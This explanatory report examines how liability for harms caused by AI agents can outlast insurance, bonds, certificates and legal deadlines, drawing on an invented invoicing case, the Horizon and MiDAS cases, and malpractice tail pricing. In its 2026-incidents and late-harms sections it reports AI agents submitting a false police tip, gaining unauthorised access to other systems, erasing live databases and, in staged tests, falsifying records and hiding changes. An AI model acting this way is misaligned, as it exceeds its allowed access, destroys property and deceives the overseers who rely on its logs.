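# Harms from AI agents that surface after the guarantees expire

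## How a guarantee can end before the harm is found

An AI agent is a computer system that takes an instruction in ordinary language, plans how to carry it out and then acts with little or no human oversight. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives placing orders, moving funds and modifying software as examples. People who depend on an agent usually want some assurance that it works properly, or that someone will pay if it does not. That assurance can be an insurance policy, a bond or a certificate. A bond is money, or a third party's promise of money up to a fixed sum, which a company forfeits if it fails in a duty and gets back when the duty ends. A certificate is a dated statement by an outside body that a product or organisation met a standard when that body examined it. All three are guarantees in a broad sense, and all three run out. Some harms come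 to light only afterwards, and the person harmed then has to find out whether anybody still has to pay.

In an invented case, a bookkeeping firm runs an invoicing agent for its customers. On 1 March 2027 the agent replaces the bank details of one customer's supplier with those of an unrelated account. The customer sends $10,000 to the wrong account on 31 March and again at the end of each month. The supplier is a sister company that reconciles its books with the customer's only every two years or so, and nobody complains. In June 2029 the two companies compare accounts and find that 27 payments, $270,000 in all, never arrived. The customer claims against the bookkeeping firm in September 2029.

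Four dates matter: the act (1 March 2027), the injury (from 31 March 2027 onwards), the discovery (June 2029) and the claim (September 2029). Latency is the time from the act to the injury, in this case thirty days. Discovery lag is the time from the act to the discovery of the harm, about 27 months. Discovery lag can be long even when latency is short. Asbestos dust takes decades to make a worker ill, whereas a misrouted payment does its damage almost at once but then goes unnoticed in the accounts. Policies, bonds and legal deadlines each depend on a different one of the four dates, so the same claim can be on time under one and too late under another.

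### The same claim under six guarantees

Businesses commonly carry general liability insurance, which covers bodily injury and property damage. Financial losses usually fall under errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional services. Suppose the bookkeeping firm has a policy whose wording covers the customer's loss and which runs for the calendar year 2027. Whether that policy pays depends on the trigger, the event that determines which year's policy applies.

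Under an occurrence policy, an injury during the policy period triggers cover. IRMI's *The Claims-Made CGL Policy*, a guide to general liability cover, stresses that the dates of the careless act and the claim are irrelevant to this trigger. The 2027 insurer therefore pays for the ten payments that went astray in 2027, $100,000, although the claim arrives some twenty months after the policy ended. The other $170,000 went missing in 2028 and 2029, and falls to whoever insured the firm in those years. This treats each payment as a separate injury, which an insurer might contest. The arrangement is good for the customer, but insurers like it less because new claims for a past year can still arrive long afterward. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites the asbestos exposures of the 1950s and 1960s, which led to very costly lawsuits decades later.

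The Virginia Administrative Code's *Rules Governing Claims-Made Liability Insurance Policies* define a claims-made policy by two conditions: the claim must first arrive during the policy period or an agreed extension, and the injury or wrongful act must fall after any "retroactive date" and before the cover ends. If the bookkeeping firm has renewed its policy every year, the 2029 insurer pays, up to the policy's limit, provided that the retroactive date is early enough. In most professional policies the retroactive date applies to the act, but in the standard American general liability form, according to IRMI, it applies to the injury. The agent changed the bank details on 1 March 2027 and no money went missing until 31 March, so a retroactive date of 15 March 2027 would defeat the customer's claim under the first wording but not under the second.

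A renewed policy may also fail to cover a new claim that is related to an earlier one. David Halbreich, a lawyer who pursues insurers on behalf of policyholders, explained in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* that insurers treat claims arising from the same or related errors as a single claim, which belongs to the year of the first one. Suppose the agent had made the same mistake for another customer, who complained in 2028. The 2029 insurer could then assign the new claim to the 2028 policy, which would cover the bookkeeping firm only if the firm had given notice at the time and the earlier claim had not used up the limit.

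Now suppose the firm let its claims-made policy lapse on 31 December 2027. No insurer pays, and the customer can recover only from the firm's own assets. The standard American general liability form includes a free extension, but it gives little help with a hidden error. According to IRMI, it covers claims that arrive within 60 days of the policy's end, and extends to five years only for incidents the policyholder reported within those 60 days. Here the 60 days ended on 29 February 2028, before anyone knew there was anything to report. A new policy bought in 2029 would probably not help either, because insurers often set the retroactive date at the day they first covered the client. For this reason, Halbreich advises against letting claims-made cover lapse at all.

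The usual remedy is tail coverage, also called an extended reporting period, which gives extra time to report claims for earlier acts, normally for an extra premium. With a two-year tail, the firm's cover accepts claims until 31 December 2029, about three months after the September claim. If the policy had ended on 30 June 2027, the tail would have expired in the month of the discovery, and the claim would have been too late.

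Even a claim made within the tail may not recover the full $270,000. A tail gives more time to make claims but doesn't cover later harm. Under the general liability wording, the policy doesn't cover injury after its last day, so the insurer would owe only the $100,000 lost in 2027. A professional policy that bases cover on the date of the act could pay the whole sum, since one error in March 2027 caused all the losses. But Halbreich told Help Net Security that tail policies often exclude any claim that involves conduct after the cut-off. He was describing companies that are sold, whose old and new insurers can each refuse a claim that spans the sale date. An insurer could make the same argument about an agent that repeats its error every month, by calling each payment after December 2027 new conduct.

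The bond is a simpler case. Suppose the bookkeeping firm deposited $100,000 with an independent holder on 1 January 2027, on terms that released the money after twelve months unless someone reported a breach. During that time the agent sent $100,000 to the wrong account, but nobody reported it, so the holder returned the deposit on 1 January 2028. The firm still owes the customer compensation, but the customer has lost the only source of payment that did not depend on the firm's solvency.

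The certificate that expired in December 2027 would not have entitled anyone to payment even while it was current. An auditor who certifies an agent reports on its state on the day of the examination and does not promise to cover later losses. The certificate still has some bearing on the dispute. Trout and colleagues expect American courts will almost never treat certification as decisive on its own, though the paperwork behind it can help a company show that it took care. They also note that a lapsed or misdescribed certificate can give an insurer grounds to dispute a claim, as already happens with security certificates in cyber insurance. If the bookkeeping firm had promised its insurer to keep the certificate current, its expiry could endanger the payout even under the policy that the firm renewed every year.

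### The right to sue and the money to pay

An insurer owes nothing unless the policyholder is liable, so the customer also needs a legal claim that has not expired. Three rules determine how long a claim lasts. A limitation period is the time allowed for suing, and it ordinarily starts when the claim accrues, meaning when the harmed person could first have sued. Because a harm may stay hidden past the deadline, many laws add a discovery rule, which starts the period when the claimant learned of the harm and its cause, or reasonably should have. A statute of repose ends liability a fixed time after some event, often the defendant's last wrongful act, even if no injury has yet appeared.

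The US Supreme Court distinguished these rules in *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014), which FindLaw reproduces. CTS ran an electronics plant in Asheville, North Carolina, where it stored toxic solvents. It sold the site in 1987 with an assurance that it was environmentally sound. In 2009 people living on and near the land learned from the federal environmental agency that their well water was contaminated, and in 2011 they sued. The state's three-year limitation period did not bar the suit, because a federal statute on hazardous waste imposed a discovery rule. But North Carolina also had a ten-year statute of repose, which had run out in 1997, twelve years before the residents learned of the contamination. The Court held that the federal statute displaced only limitation periods, so the residents lost. The Court reasoned that limitation periods exist to make claimants act promptly, so judges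 can pause them for a diligent claimant delayed by extraordinary circumstances. Judges cannot pause statutes of repose, because their purpose is to free defendants after a set time.

A claimant also cannot count on a discovery rule where the legislature has not written one. The Congressional Research Service (2020) describes a Supreme Court ruling against a consumer who sued a debt collector within a year of learning about an alleged violation. The statute allowed one year from the violation itself, and the Court declined to count the year from when the consumer learned of it.

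English law would apply all three rules to the invoicing customer. For negligence that causes hidden loss other than personal injury, the *Latent Damage Act 1986* allows six years from accrual, or three years from the date of knowledge if that ends later, and bars every claim fifteen years after the last negligent act. If the damage began with the first payment, the six years end on 31 March 2033. Three years from June 2029 would end sooner, so the discovery rule does not extend the deadline. If the customer had found the error in 2035, it could have sued until 2038. If it had found the error in 2041, the fifteen-year limit would have stopped it from suing after 1 March 2042, or somewhat later if a court counted the later payments as further negligent acts. A claim for breach of contract gets no extension for late knowledge. According to the law firm CMS's *Latent Damage Act*, it expires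 six years after the breach, or twelve if the parties signed a deed.

On those dates, the customer's claim of September 2029 is well within the time limit, but it may not produce any money. Under the Act, the three-year period starts once a reasonable person would think the damage serious enough to sue over. That test assumes a defendant "able to satisfy a judgment", which the real defendant may not be. If the bookkeeping firm closed in 2028 and its claims-made policy ended with it, the customer has a good claim against a judgment-proof company, one whose assets are too small to pay or which no longer exists.

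An English law firm that closes must buy at least six years of run-off cover, the British name for a tail, as Lester Aldridge's *Solicitors Indemnity Fund* explains, but a client can have up to fifteen years from the work to claim for negligence. A client who discovers a botched will or house purchase eight years after the firm closed may therefore have a valid claim and no insurer to pay it. Weightmans' *Post six year run-off cover* quotes figures from the regulator showing that 9% of all negligence claims between 1987 and 2016 came six to fifteen years after the work, and that these were worth £217 million in total. Fewer clients than this were left without an insurer, because the count runs from the end of the work and many of the firms were presumably still trading and insured. The profession nevertheless kept a separate fund for clients of firms that had been closed for more than six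 years and had no successor. When that fund was due to stop taking new claims in September 2023, the regulator's board decided to keep the same level of protection through its own scheme, according to the SRA's *Consumer protection for post six-year negligence*.

The right to claim can also expire while there is still money to pay the claim. Even if CTS had held old, well-funded occurrence policies, the Asheville residents could not have collected from them, because the statute of repose had extinguished the liability that the policies insured. The liability window, the period when a harmed person can still claim and someone can still pay, ends as soon as either becomes impossible.

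### Three companies behind one agent

The bookkeeping firm is the agent's operator, the company that uses it. Another company, the developer, probably built the agent, and a third, the model supplier, trained the language model it runs on. Trout and colleagues argue that all three need insurance, both for their own losses and for their liability to others. The EU's AI Act makes similar distinctions, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives a practical reason for these companies to share the work of controlling risk. A model supplier can restrain what the model tends to do, but it cannot fully foresee the risks that arise once others connect the model to particular tools and deploy it in particular settings.

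The supplier, the developer and the operator could all have contributed to the misrouted payments. The supplier's model may have misread an invoice, the developer may have left out a check on changed bank details, and the operator may have let the agent alter those details without anyone's approval. If the supplier released the model in 2026 and the operator set the agent's permissions in February 2027, a statute of repose that runs from each defendant's last act may end the supplier's liability first. The companies' guarantees will also differ. The operator might have a claims-made policy in force, the developer might have a policy that lapsed when its funding ran out, and the supplier might have no outside cover but large assets of its own.

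It is unsettled how a court would divide liability among them. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that the agent's provider should answer for actions outside the agent's authority and for failing to keep required logs, and the account holder for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding required warnings. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), however, reports that no legal regime yet apportions responsibility along such a chain and that no court has ruled on an agent's act as such. A customer who sues the wrong defendant in 2029 may run out of time to sue the right one.

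The operator's insurer may also decline to pay for failures that began in the model. Trout and colleagues recommend this exclusion for now because one faulty model could set off thousands of claims at once. They concede that without proper technical logs it is often impossible to tell a model's error from a mistake in how someone configured the agent. In the invoicing case, the relevant logs date from March 2027. If the companies delete them after a year, the evidence will be gone fifteen months before the customer knows to ask for it.

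## How late harms from software and AI agents have come to light

The invoicing case is invented, but older automated systems have done real damage that took years to put right. Two of them, an accounting system in British post offices and a fraud detector in Michigan, left long records of dates, claims and payments, much longer than the record for AI agents.

### Horizon: known losses with an unknown cause

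The Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in about September 1999 and finished by early 2002, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, had to answer for the cash that Horizon recorded. Errors in the system made some branches look short of money. The Post Office treated the shortfalls as real, made subpostmasters repay them and prosecuted some for theft or false accounting. A group of 555 claimants took the Post Office to the High Court, which found in 2019, about twenty years after the earliest errors, that Horizon had contained bugs capable of producing false shortfalls.

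A subpostmaster who had to repay a shortfall knew about the loss immediately but could not see its cause, because each saw only one branch's accounts and could not inspect the software. In the invoicing case, nobody noticed that money was missing, although anyone who checked the bank details would have found out why. A discovery rule has to deal with both situations.

Courts convicted at least 566 people in the Post Office Horizon cases. That minimum adds 540 people who had accepted an interim payment from the scheme for quashed convictions to 26 members of the High Court group who had already settled under an earlier scheme, as reported in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). The true number is higher, because the minimum leaves out anyone who never applied and anyone outside the High Court group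 who settled early. Courts at first overturned convictions case by case, and in 2024 Parliament passed an act that quashed others together.

By the end of July 2026, more than 13,300 claimants had received about £1,666 million through five schemes.

| Scheme | Who it is for | Who runs or ran it | Paid by 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Shortfall Scheme | Current and former postmasters with shortfalls | Post Office | £1,026 million |
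| Horizon Convictions Redress Scheme | People with quashed convictions | Government | £319 million |
| Group Litigation Order scheme | The 492 members of the High Court group without convictions | Government | £235 million |
| Overturned Convictions scheme (closed June 2025) | People whose convictions the courts overturned | Post Office | £68 million |
| Shortfall Scheme appeals | Shortfall claimants who contest their outcome | Government | £17 million |

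The state owns the Post Office and has added money, so taxpayers have borne much of the cost. A private software company facing a bill of that size could easily have become judgment-proof. *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026) puts the legal costs of administering the schemes at £126.1 million, on top of the redress itself.

Ordinary legal deadlines would have defeated many of these claims. A negligence claim over an error made in 2000 would normally have expired by 2015 under the fifteen-year limit, four years before the judgment, unless the claimant could prove deliberate concealment. The Shortfall Scheme had its own application deadlines, which changed. It was due to close on 27 November 2020, but the Post Office accepted applications until March 2021, by which time it had 2,417 eligible claims, according to figures the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry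 published in 2025. In October 2022 the government announced funding for people who had missed the date, and the scheme reopened. It closed to new applications on 31 January 2026, according to the Post Office's *Horizon Shortfall Scheme*.

By July 2026 the Post Office had counted 12,192 eligible late claims out of 14,609, or five in every six. If the first deadline had held, those late claimants would have received nothing from the scheme. But not all of them discovered the harm late. More than 9,300 claimants took a fixed sum, averaging about £75,000, which spared them a full assessment of their losses. Some had probably known for years that Horizon was to blame but had not thought a claim worth the trouble. People who claimed on time did not always do better, and the Post Office has since paid about £120 million in top-ups to people who had already settled.

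Some users of Capture, an accounting program that branches used before Horizon, waited even longer. The government opened a redress scheme for them only on 29 October 2025, and *Post Office Capture financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) records payments of just over £8.5 million.

### MiDAS: when the six months began

The dispute in Michigan was over a much shorter deadline. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used an automated system, MiDAS, to look for fraud among people who had received unemployment benefits. There were 62,784 accusations of fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Supreme Court sustains legal option for falsely accused jobless claimants*. The Agency demanded the benefits back with penalties and interest, and if people did not pay, it took the money from their wages and tax refunds.

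Grant Bauserman received such a demand, for $19,910, on 3 December 2014. He appealed online the next day, and his former employer confirmed in writing that he had not worked there while drawing benefits. The Agency kept sending him notices regardless, and in June 2015 it seized his federal and state tax refunds. Bauserman sued that September. Three weeks later the Agency declared its findings void, and it then returned the money.

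Bauserman, Teddy Broe and Karl Williams argued that the Agency had taken their property without due process, meaning adequate notice and a chance to be heard. Michigan law gave them six months to file, counted from "the happening of the event giving rise to the cause of action". The courts disagreed about which event that was. The trial court counted from the day the Agency withdrew its accusation, and let the suit go ahead. The Court of Appeals counted from the original fraud notice, which made all three men's claims too late. The Michigan Supreme Court counted from the first seizure of money (*Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, 2019, opinion by Justice Markman).

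| Plaintiff | Fraud notice | Six months from the notice | First seizure | Six months from the seizure | Joined the suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bauserman | 3 December 2014 | 3 June 2015 | June 2015 | December 2015 | 9 September 2015 |
| Broe | 15 July 2014 | 15 January 2015 | May 2015 | November 2015 | 19 October 2015 |
| Williams | 22 June 2012 | 22 December 2012 | 16 May 2014 at the latest | 16 November 2014 | 19 October 2015 |

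The Court of Appeals had a respectable argument that the claim accrued when the notices went out. A due-process claim concerns unfair procedure, and the procedure was already unfair by then. On that view the seizures were only the damage that followed, and a Michigan statute provides that a claim accrues when the wrong is done "regardless of the time when damage results". The Agency also cited a case in which the US Supreme Court had allowed suspended school pupils nominal damages of up to a dollar for the lack of a hearing, even if they had suffered no other injury.

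Markman answered that the constitution guarantees fair procedure only when the state takes life, liberty or property, so nobody suffers a harm they can sue over until the state takes something. The pupils had already lost their schooling when they sued. But until the Agency seized the money, it could still have offered a proper hearing or dropped the demand, and then there would have been nothing to compensate.

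The dates support Markman's reading. Bauserman's six months ended on 3 June 2015 if counted from the notice, and the Agency took his refunds later that month, so he would have lost the right to sue over the seizure before it happened. Broe's position was arguably worse, since he said that the Agency had sent its notices to an online account he no longer opened because he had found work. If the deadline runs from a notice, it can pass before someone who hasn't read the notice knows there is a dispute, whereas a missing tax refund is harder to overlook.

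Williams still lost, because his employer had started deducting money from his wages by May 2014 and he joined the suit eleven months after the resulting deadline. The Agency had not withdrawn its accusation against him and was still taking his tax refunds to cover the debt. The trial court's reading would have suited him best, because it starts the period for suing only when the authority admits its mistake. Under that reading, however, a defendant could be sued for as long as it admitted nothing.

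The ruling settled only whether the claims were on time. According to a later opinion on State Court Report, the Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the plaintiffs had a valid constitutional claim.

For an agent that acts now and causes a loss later, choosing between the notice and the seizure means choosing whether the deadline runs from the act or the injury. The two dates were six months apart for Bauserman and nearly two years apart for Williams. A short deadline that runs from the act can expire before the injury occurs. The Michigan holding avoids this, but it gives no extra time to someone whose injury is hidden, like the customer in the invoicing case.

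### Agent incidents in 2026

The incidents involving AI agents have so far come to light much sooner. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The company found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which draws on a local television station. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) confirms, and published a wider account of such episodes two days later.

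The discovery lag was therefore 72 days for Anthropic and 81 for the police. The tip seems to have done little damage, because the website had marked it as spam and nobody had forwarded it to detectives. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of all the cases it covers as "minimal". Even so, 72 days is long enough to matter for insurance. If a claims-made policy on the standard American form had ended on the day of the tip, its free sixty-day extension would have run out on 16 September, twelve days before anyone knew there was something to report.

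Another incident went unnoticed for about seven months. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, the stored records of what a model did, but the search missed some relevant transcripts. In August, while gathering material for the outside evaluator METR, the company found a fourth case, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, according to its September assessment of the four incidents. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no further case of similar or greater severity.

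Harms from agents in ordinary use probably take longer to surface than these did. Anthropic ran the tests itself, kept the transcripts and had strong reasons to search them. Even so, its first search missed a serious case, and the false tip, a milder event, came to light only after the company had reported the results of the broader search. A bookkeeping firm that uses an invoicing agent has no comparable staff or tools, and may not keep its logs for seven months. The police could not realistically have found the false tip on their own either, since nothing in their records showed that it came from a machine.

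People notice deleted data much sooner. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS Software erased the company's live databases and their backups in nine seconds. The most recent surviving copy was three months old, according to *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026), an opinion piece by the co-founder of a company called Truscott. A business that loses its live database will almost certainly notice right away, so the act, the injury and the discovery happen at nearly the same time. Any policy in force that day would still be in force when the company reported the loss. The insurer might still refuse to pay because of what the policy covers, but not because of the dates. Salangsang points out that cyber policies usually assume an intruder, and no intruder was involved at PocketOS.

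### Harms that tend to surface late

People quickly discover a harm that stops something they need that day, so the harms that stay hidden are the ones that leave everything seeming to work.

Corrupted records are the clearest example, because a wrong entry in an account, a medical file or a stock list looks exactly like a right one and stays in place until somebody compares it with an independent source. Horizon's false balances lasted because the Post Office trusted its own system over the subpostmasters' objections. Agents can also falsify records in ways that make checking harder. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes tests in which agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. The tests were staged, so they show that agents can do this, but not how often it happens in real work. If an agent both does the work and writes the log of it, the operator may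 have no independent source to check against.

A security flaw in code can take even longer to come to light, because it may cause no injury for years. Suppose an agent writes a login page in 2027 that admits anyone who enters a password in a certain unusual form. Customers with ordinary passwords notice nothing. In 2031 an attacker finds the flaw and copies the customer database. Because the original data are still in place, the company may not learn of the theft until 2032. The latency is four years and the discovery lag is five. An occurrence policy for 2027 would not cover the theft, because the injury happened in 2031, and a statute of repose that runs from the act could expire before the theft. Corrupted records rarely combine the two delays, since the loss often begins soon after the wrong entry.

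Biased decisions stay hidden for a different reason. A person whom an agent turns down for a loan or a job sees only one refusal, which may look plausible, and may never have a reason to question it. Finding the bias requires comparing many decisions, and usually only the company that runs the agent has all of them. The people whom MiDAS accused of fraud were better placed in one respect, because the accusation was specific and Bauserman could tell at once that it was false.

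When an agent's work gets worse slowly, it is hard to say when the harmful act took place. An agent that sorts insurance claims might make slightly more mistakes each month as the claims change but its instructions stay the same. No single day's output looks wrong, so it is difficult to say when an insurance policy was triggered or when a limitation period began.

### Why the known cases do not give a distribution

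The cases above can't be used to estimate what share of agent harms surface within one, five or fifteen years, which an insurer or regulator would want to know when setting the length of a guarantee. Two of the three agent incidents come from one company's tests and became public because that company searched for them and chose to publish. Horizon and MiDAS became famous because so many people suffered, so they are not typical of software errors either.

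Early counts of agent incidents will also make harms look quicker to surface than they are. If a company started using an agent in January 2025, every error by the agent that it had found by December 2026 had a discovery lag of less than two years. An error that takes five years to surface would not yet be in the count. This bias will shrink only as the agents' old work ages.

Trout and colleagues would start by collecting better data. They want insurers and reinsurers to build a shared database that combines public incidents with policyholders' private reports. They also want governments to require disclosure of severe AI incidents and to run a voluntary, anonymous reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation. To measure discovery lags, such a database would have to record both when the agent acted and when somebody reported the harm.

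Even a good database would describe only the past. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, and they warn that conventional actuarial models will always trail the technology. The problem is worse for data on discovery lags than for most insurance data, because nobody can observe a ten-year lag in less than ten years. By then the agents that caused it will be long out of use, and their replacements may make different mistakes.

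## Medical malpractice insurance and the price of tail coverage

Insurers of American doctors faced the problem of late claims half a century ago and have since collected the kind of data that nobody yet has for AI agents. A patient may not notice the harm from a doctor's mistake for years, or may not connect it with the treatment. Until the mid-1970s most doctors held occurrence policies, under which the company that insured the doctor in the year of the injury had to pay, however late the claim came. The insurer had to set its price before that year began, without knowing how many patients would eventually sue or how much juries would award them by then.

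### Why insurers gave up occurrence policies

For a long time this guesswork did little harm. Marker and Mohl (1980), in *Rating Claims-Made Insurance Policies*, recall that in the 1950s hardly anyone sued a doctor, and premiums were steady or falling. During the 1960s claims became larger and more frequent. The change did not show in insurers' accounts because they set aside too little for claims that patients had yet to bring over past treatment, which actuaries call "incurred but not reported".

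In the early 1970s share prices collapsed and inflation soared, while price controls held premiums down. Insurers had to add to their reserves for earlier years' policies just as they were charging too little for new ones. Some asked regulators for enormous premium increases, but struggled to justify them because the claims hadn't been filed yet. Where regulators refused, insurers left the market, and at least one went bankrupt. Doctors began to worry whether they could buy insurance at any price.

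Mohl was an actuary at St. Paul Fire and Marine, the largest malpractice insurer in the country, and the paper gives the company's own reasoning. Malpractice had once been a minor part of its business, but by then a wrong guess about unreported claims could have endangered the whole company. St. Paul had to either leave the market or find a way to price the risk one year at a time, which it did in 1975 by moving all its malpractice business to claims-made policies.

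Michael McManus, in a review of *Rating Claims-Made Insurance Policies*, writes that many doctors objected to claims-made policies at first, largely because they feared that tail coverage would be expensive or unavailable. A few states never approved the policies, and St. Paul stopped insuring doctors there. In many other states the medical society endorsed them, and many doctor-owned insurers later adopted them. By the mid-1980s claims-made policies had spread to general business liability.

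### How late the claims arrive

The most detailed figures come from the GAO, which audits for the US Congress. Its *Medical Malpractice Closed Claims* used a sample from 25 insurers to estimate the pattern for about 73,000 claims closed in 1984.

| Time from injury to claim | Share of claims | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 months | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| 13 to 24 months | 32.6% | 81.4% |
| 25 to 36 months | 12.2% | 93.6% |
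| 37 to 219 months | 6.4% | 100% |

The average lag was 16.4 months, and later studies give similar figures. *Medical Malpractice Insurance Claims in Seven States, 2000-2004* (Cohen and Hughes, 2007) reports state averages from 15 months in Florida to 24 in Nevada. ECRI's *Average Duration of Malpractice Claims, Common Contributing Factors* (2013) summarises a study of 40,916 doctors that found an average of 22.8 months. Lags seem to be shorter for hospitals. Milliman's *Hospital professional liability database* gives averages of about 0.8 to 1.4 years, depending on the size of the payment.

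These figures measure the time until a claim, which is longer than the discovery lag if a patient waits to act after discovering the harm. But they leave out everyone who never found the harm or found it too late to sue. GAO warned that state limitation periods may distort the pattern.

The few very late claims probably account for more of the money than their number suggests. Obstetric errors made up about 8% of all claims in GAO's study but about a quarter of those that patients filed after more than three years. Insurers' payments for injuries at birth averaged $300,500, compared with $80,741 for all paid claims. The Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *Medical malpractice annual report* (2025) still shows a wide gap, with payments for newborns averaging $2.5 million between 2020 and 2024, compared with about $778,000 overall.

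Even a fairly prompt claim often arrives after the policy year in which the treatment took place. If an operation goes wrong in October and the patient claims the following June, only eight months have passed, but the claim falls in the next calendar year. If doctors' work is spread evenly over the year, GAO's figures imply that only about a quarter of the claims arrive before the year ends.

Insurers in 1975 had little of this information. According to McManus, most companies had not recorded the date each claim came in, because the industry's statistical agency did not ask for it until 1976. St. Paul had kept those dates, so it could work out claims-made prices from its old occurrence policies.

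### Why claims-made premiums are more accurate

Marker and Mohl explain the advantage with a numerical example. Suppose the claims that reached an insurer last year cost $1,000, with $200 coming from each of the last five years of treatment. The insurer expects each $200 amount to rise by $20 a year.

Next year's claims-made policy covers the claims that arrive next year, which should cost five times $220, or $1,100. An occurrence policy sold at the same time covers claims from next year's treatment, which will arrive over five years and cost $220, $240, $260, $280 and $300, or $1,300 in all. The occurrence policy costs more because it includes four more years of rising costs, which the insurer has to forecast.

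The forecast can be wrong if costs rise by $30 a year instead of $20, or if patients start to file claims later, so that $20 of claims moves from each year into the next.

| What differs from the forecast | Shortfall in the claims-made premium | Shortfall in the occurrence premium |
|---|---|---|
| Costs rise faster | 4.5% | 11.5% |
| Patients claim later | None | 6.2% |
| Both | 4.5% | 17.7% |

When claims arrive later, a claims-made insurer is no worse off, at least for a doctor it has covered for some years, because claims delayed from the year before replace those delayed into the next year. An occurrence insurer, however, pays the delayed claims at later, higher prices.

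After five years, the occurrence insurer in this example should be holding $2,400 in reserve for claims that haven't arrived, and either mistake would mean it needs $2,600. A claims-made insurer needs no such reserve, but it earns less investment income because it holds premiums for less time before paying them out.

An occurrence insurer could not have solved the problem by selling more policies. Bad luck with individual doctors averages out across many policies, but inflation or a change in jury attitudes raises the cost of every doctor's claims at once. *Claims-Made and Reported Policies and Insurer Profitability in Medical Malpractice* (2011) therefore describes the claims-made policy as a response to "undiversifiable uncertainty". That uncertainty remains, and the Washington commissioner's report still warns that an insurer's first estimate of a year's malpractice losses may be very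 inaccurate.

### The cost of leaving after one year or five

A claims-made policy is cheap at first and becomes more expensive, because in its first year it covers very little past work. Suppose each year of a doctor's treatment produces claims costing 100, of which patients report 30 in the same year, 30 in the next, and 20, 10 and 10 in the three years after that. This example assumes that costs do not rise and that the insurer charges nothing for expenses or profit.

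The first year's premium is 30. In the second year the insurer must cover 30 in claims from that year's treatment and 30 from the year before, so it charges 60. The next three premiums are 80, 90 and 100, and the price then stays level.

If the doctor stops after five years, 140 in claims is still to come: 70 from the fifth year's treatment, 40 from the fourth, 20 from the third and 10 from the second. A fair price for the tail is therefore 140, or 1.4 times the last premium. With the 360 already paid in premiums, the doctor pays 500 in total, the same as for five occurrence policies at 100 each.

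| Doctor leaves after | Premiums paid so far | Last premium | Fair price of the tail | Tail as a multiple of the last premium | Tail as a share of the whole cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30 | 30 | 70 | 2.3 | 70% |
| 2 years | 90 | 60 | 110 | 1.8 | 55% |
| 3 years | 170 | 80 | 130 | 1.6 | 43% |
| 5 years | 360 | 100 | 140 | 1.4 | 28% |
| 20 years | 1,860 | 100 | 140 | 1.4 | 7% |

For a doctor with a long career, the tail is a modest final expense, but a doctor who leaves after one year has paid only 30 and still needs 70 of cover. When an activity is short compared with the delay in its claims, most of its insurance cost is in the tail. A company that runs an AI agent for a year and then closes would be in the same position if its claims arrived at a similar pace. A company that stays in business and replaces the agent can avoid buying a tail by renewing its policy with the original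 retroactive date, as long as the policy still covers the old agent's work.

The share depends on how quickly claims come in. When the industry's statistical agency drew up claims-made rates in the 1970s, it set the first year at 50% of an adequate occurrence rate and the fifth at 90%. McManus remarks that this temporary saving helped sell the new policies. An example in Marker and Mohl's paper uses a slower pattern, in which a low-risk doctor's expected claims in the first year are a fifth of those under a long-running policy. A buyer who looks only at the first premium could therefore think the risk is low when the claims are just slow to arrive.

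### What doctors pay for a tail

St. Paul promised its policyholders that they could always buy a tail, which its actuaries thought rather dangerous. Doctors could use it to turn a claims-made policy into occurrence cover at any time, bringing back the forecasting problem the company was trying to escape. St. Paul reduced the danger by selling the tail in three annual instalments and pricing each separately. Only the third covered claims without a time limit, and by then few claims were still to come. Because three bills of unknown size could cause hardship for some doctors, the company also offered a single payment on death, disability or retirement.

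Doctors now usually buy tail coverage with a single payment, and Chelle Law's *How Much is Tail Coverage?* (2025) puts the deadline at 30 to 60 days after the policy ends. The law firm quotes 150% to 200% of the last annual premium for low-risk doctors, and 200% to 300% for specialists such as obstetricians and neurosurgeons. Bay Legal's *California Medical Malpractice Tail Coverage* gives a range of 150% to 300%, while The White Coat Investor's *Malpractice Tail Coverage in the Age of Nuclear Verdicts* says two to three times the premium. The Doctors Company's *Extended Reporting Period (Tail) Coverage for Malpractice Insurance* starts lower, at one year's premium. These are rough figures from businesses that sell tail coverage or write for doctors who need it, not from surveys of completed sales.

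Most of the quoted figures are above the 1.4 in the worked example. Rising claim costs, the insurer's expenses and a longer wait for claims would all push the price up, as would the insurer's suspicion that doctors who expect to be sued are the most eager to buy.

A recent increase in premiums also makes tail coverage more expensive. Medical Economics (2026) reports American Medical Association figures showing that 39.9% of malpractice premiums rose in 2025 and only 3.1% fell. If an insurer prices the tail as a multiple of the last premium, a doctor who leaves just after an increase pays for coverage of all the earlier years at the higher rate.

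Doctors may have to pay for tail coverage early in their careers. More than half of new doctors change jobs within five years of finishing their training, according to Medical Economics' *Extended reporting period, or tail, coverage for medical malpractice insurance* (2025). A doctor who changes jobs doesn't need a tail if the new insurer agrees to keep the old retroactive date. Marker and Mohl expected that once claims-made policies became universal, doctors would carry their retroactive dates from one insurer to the next.

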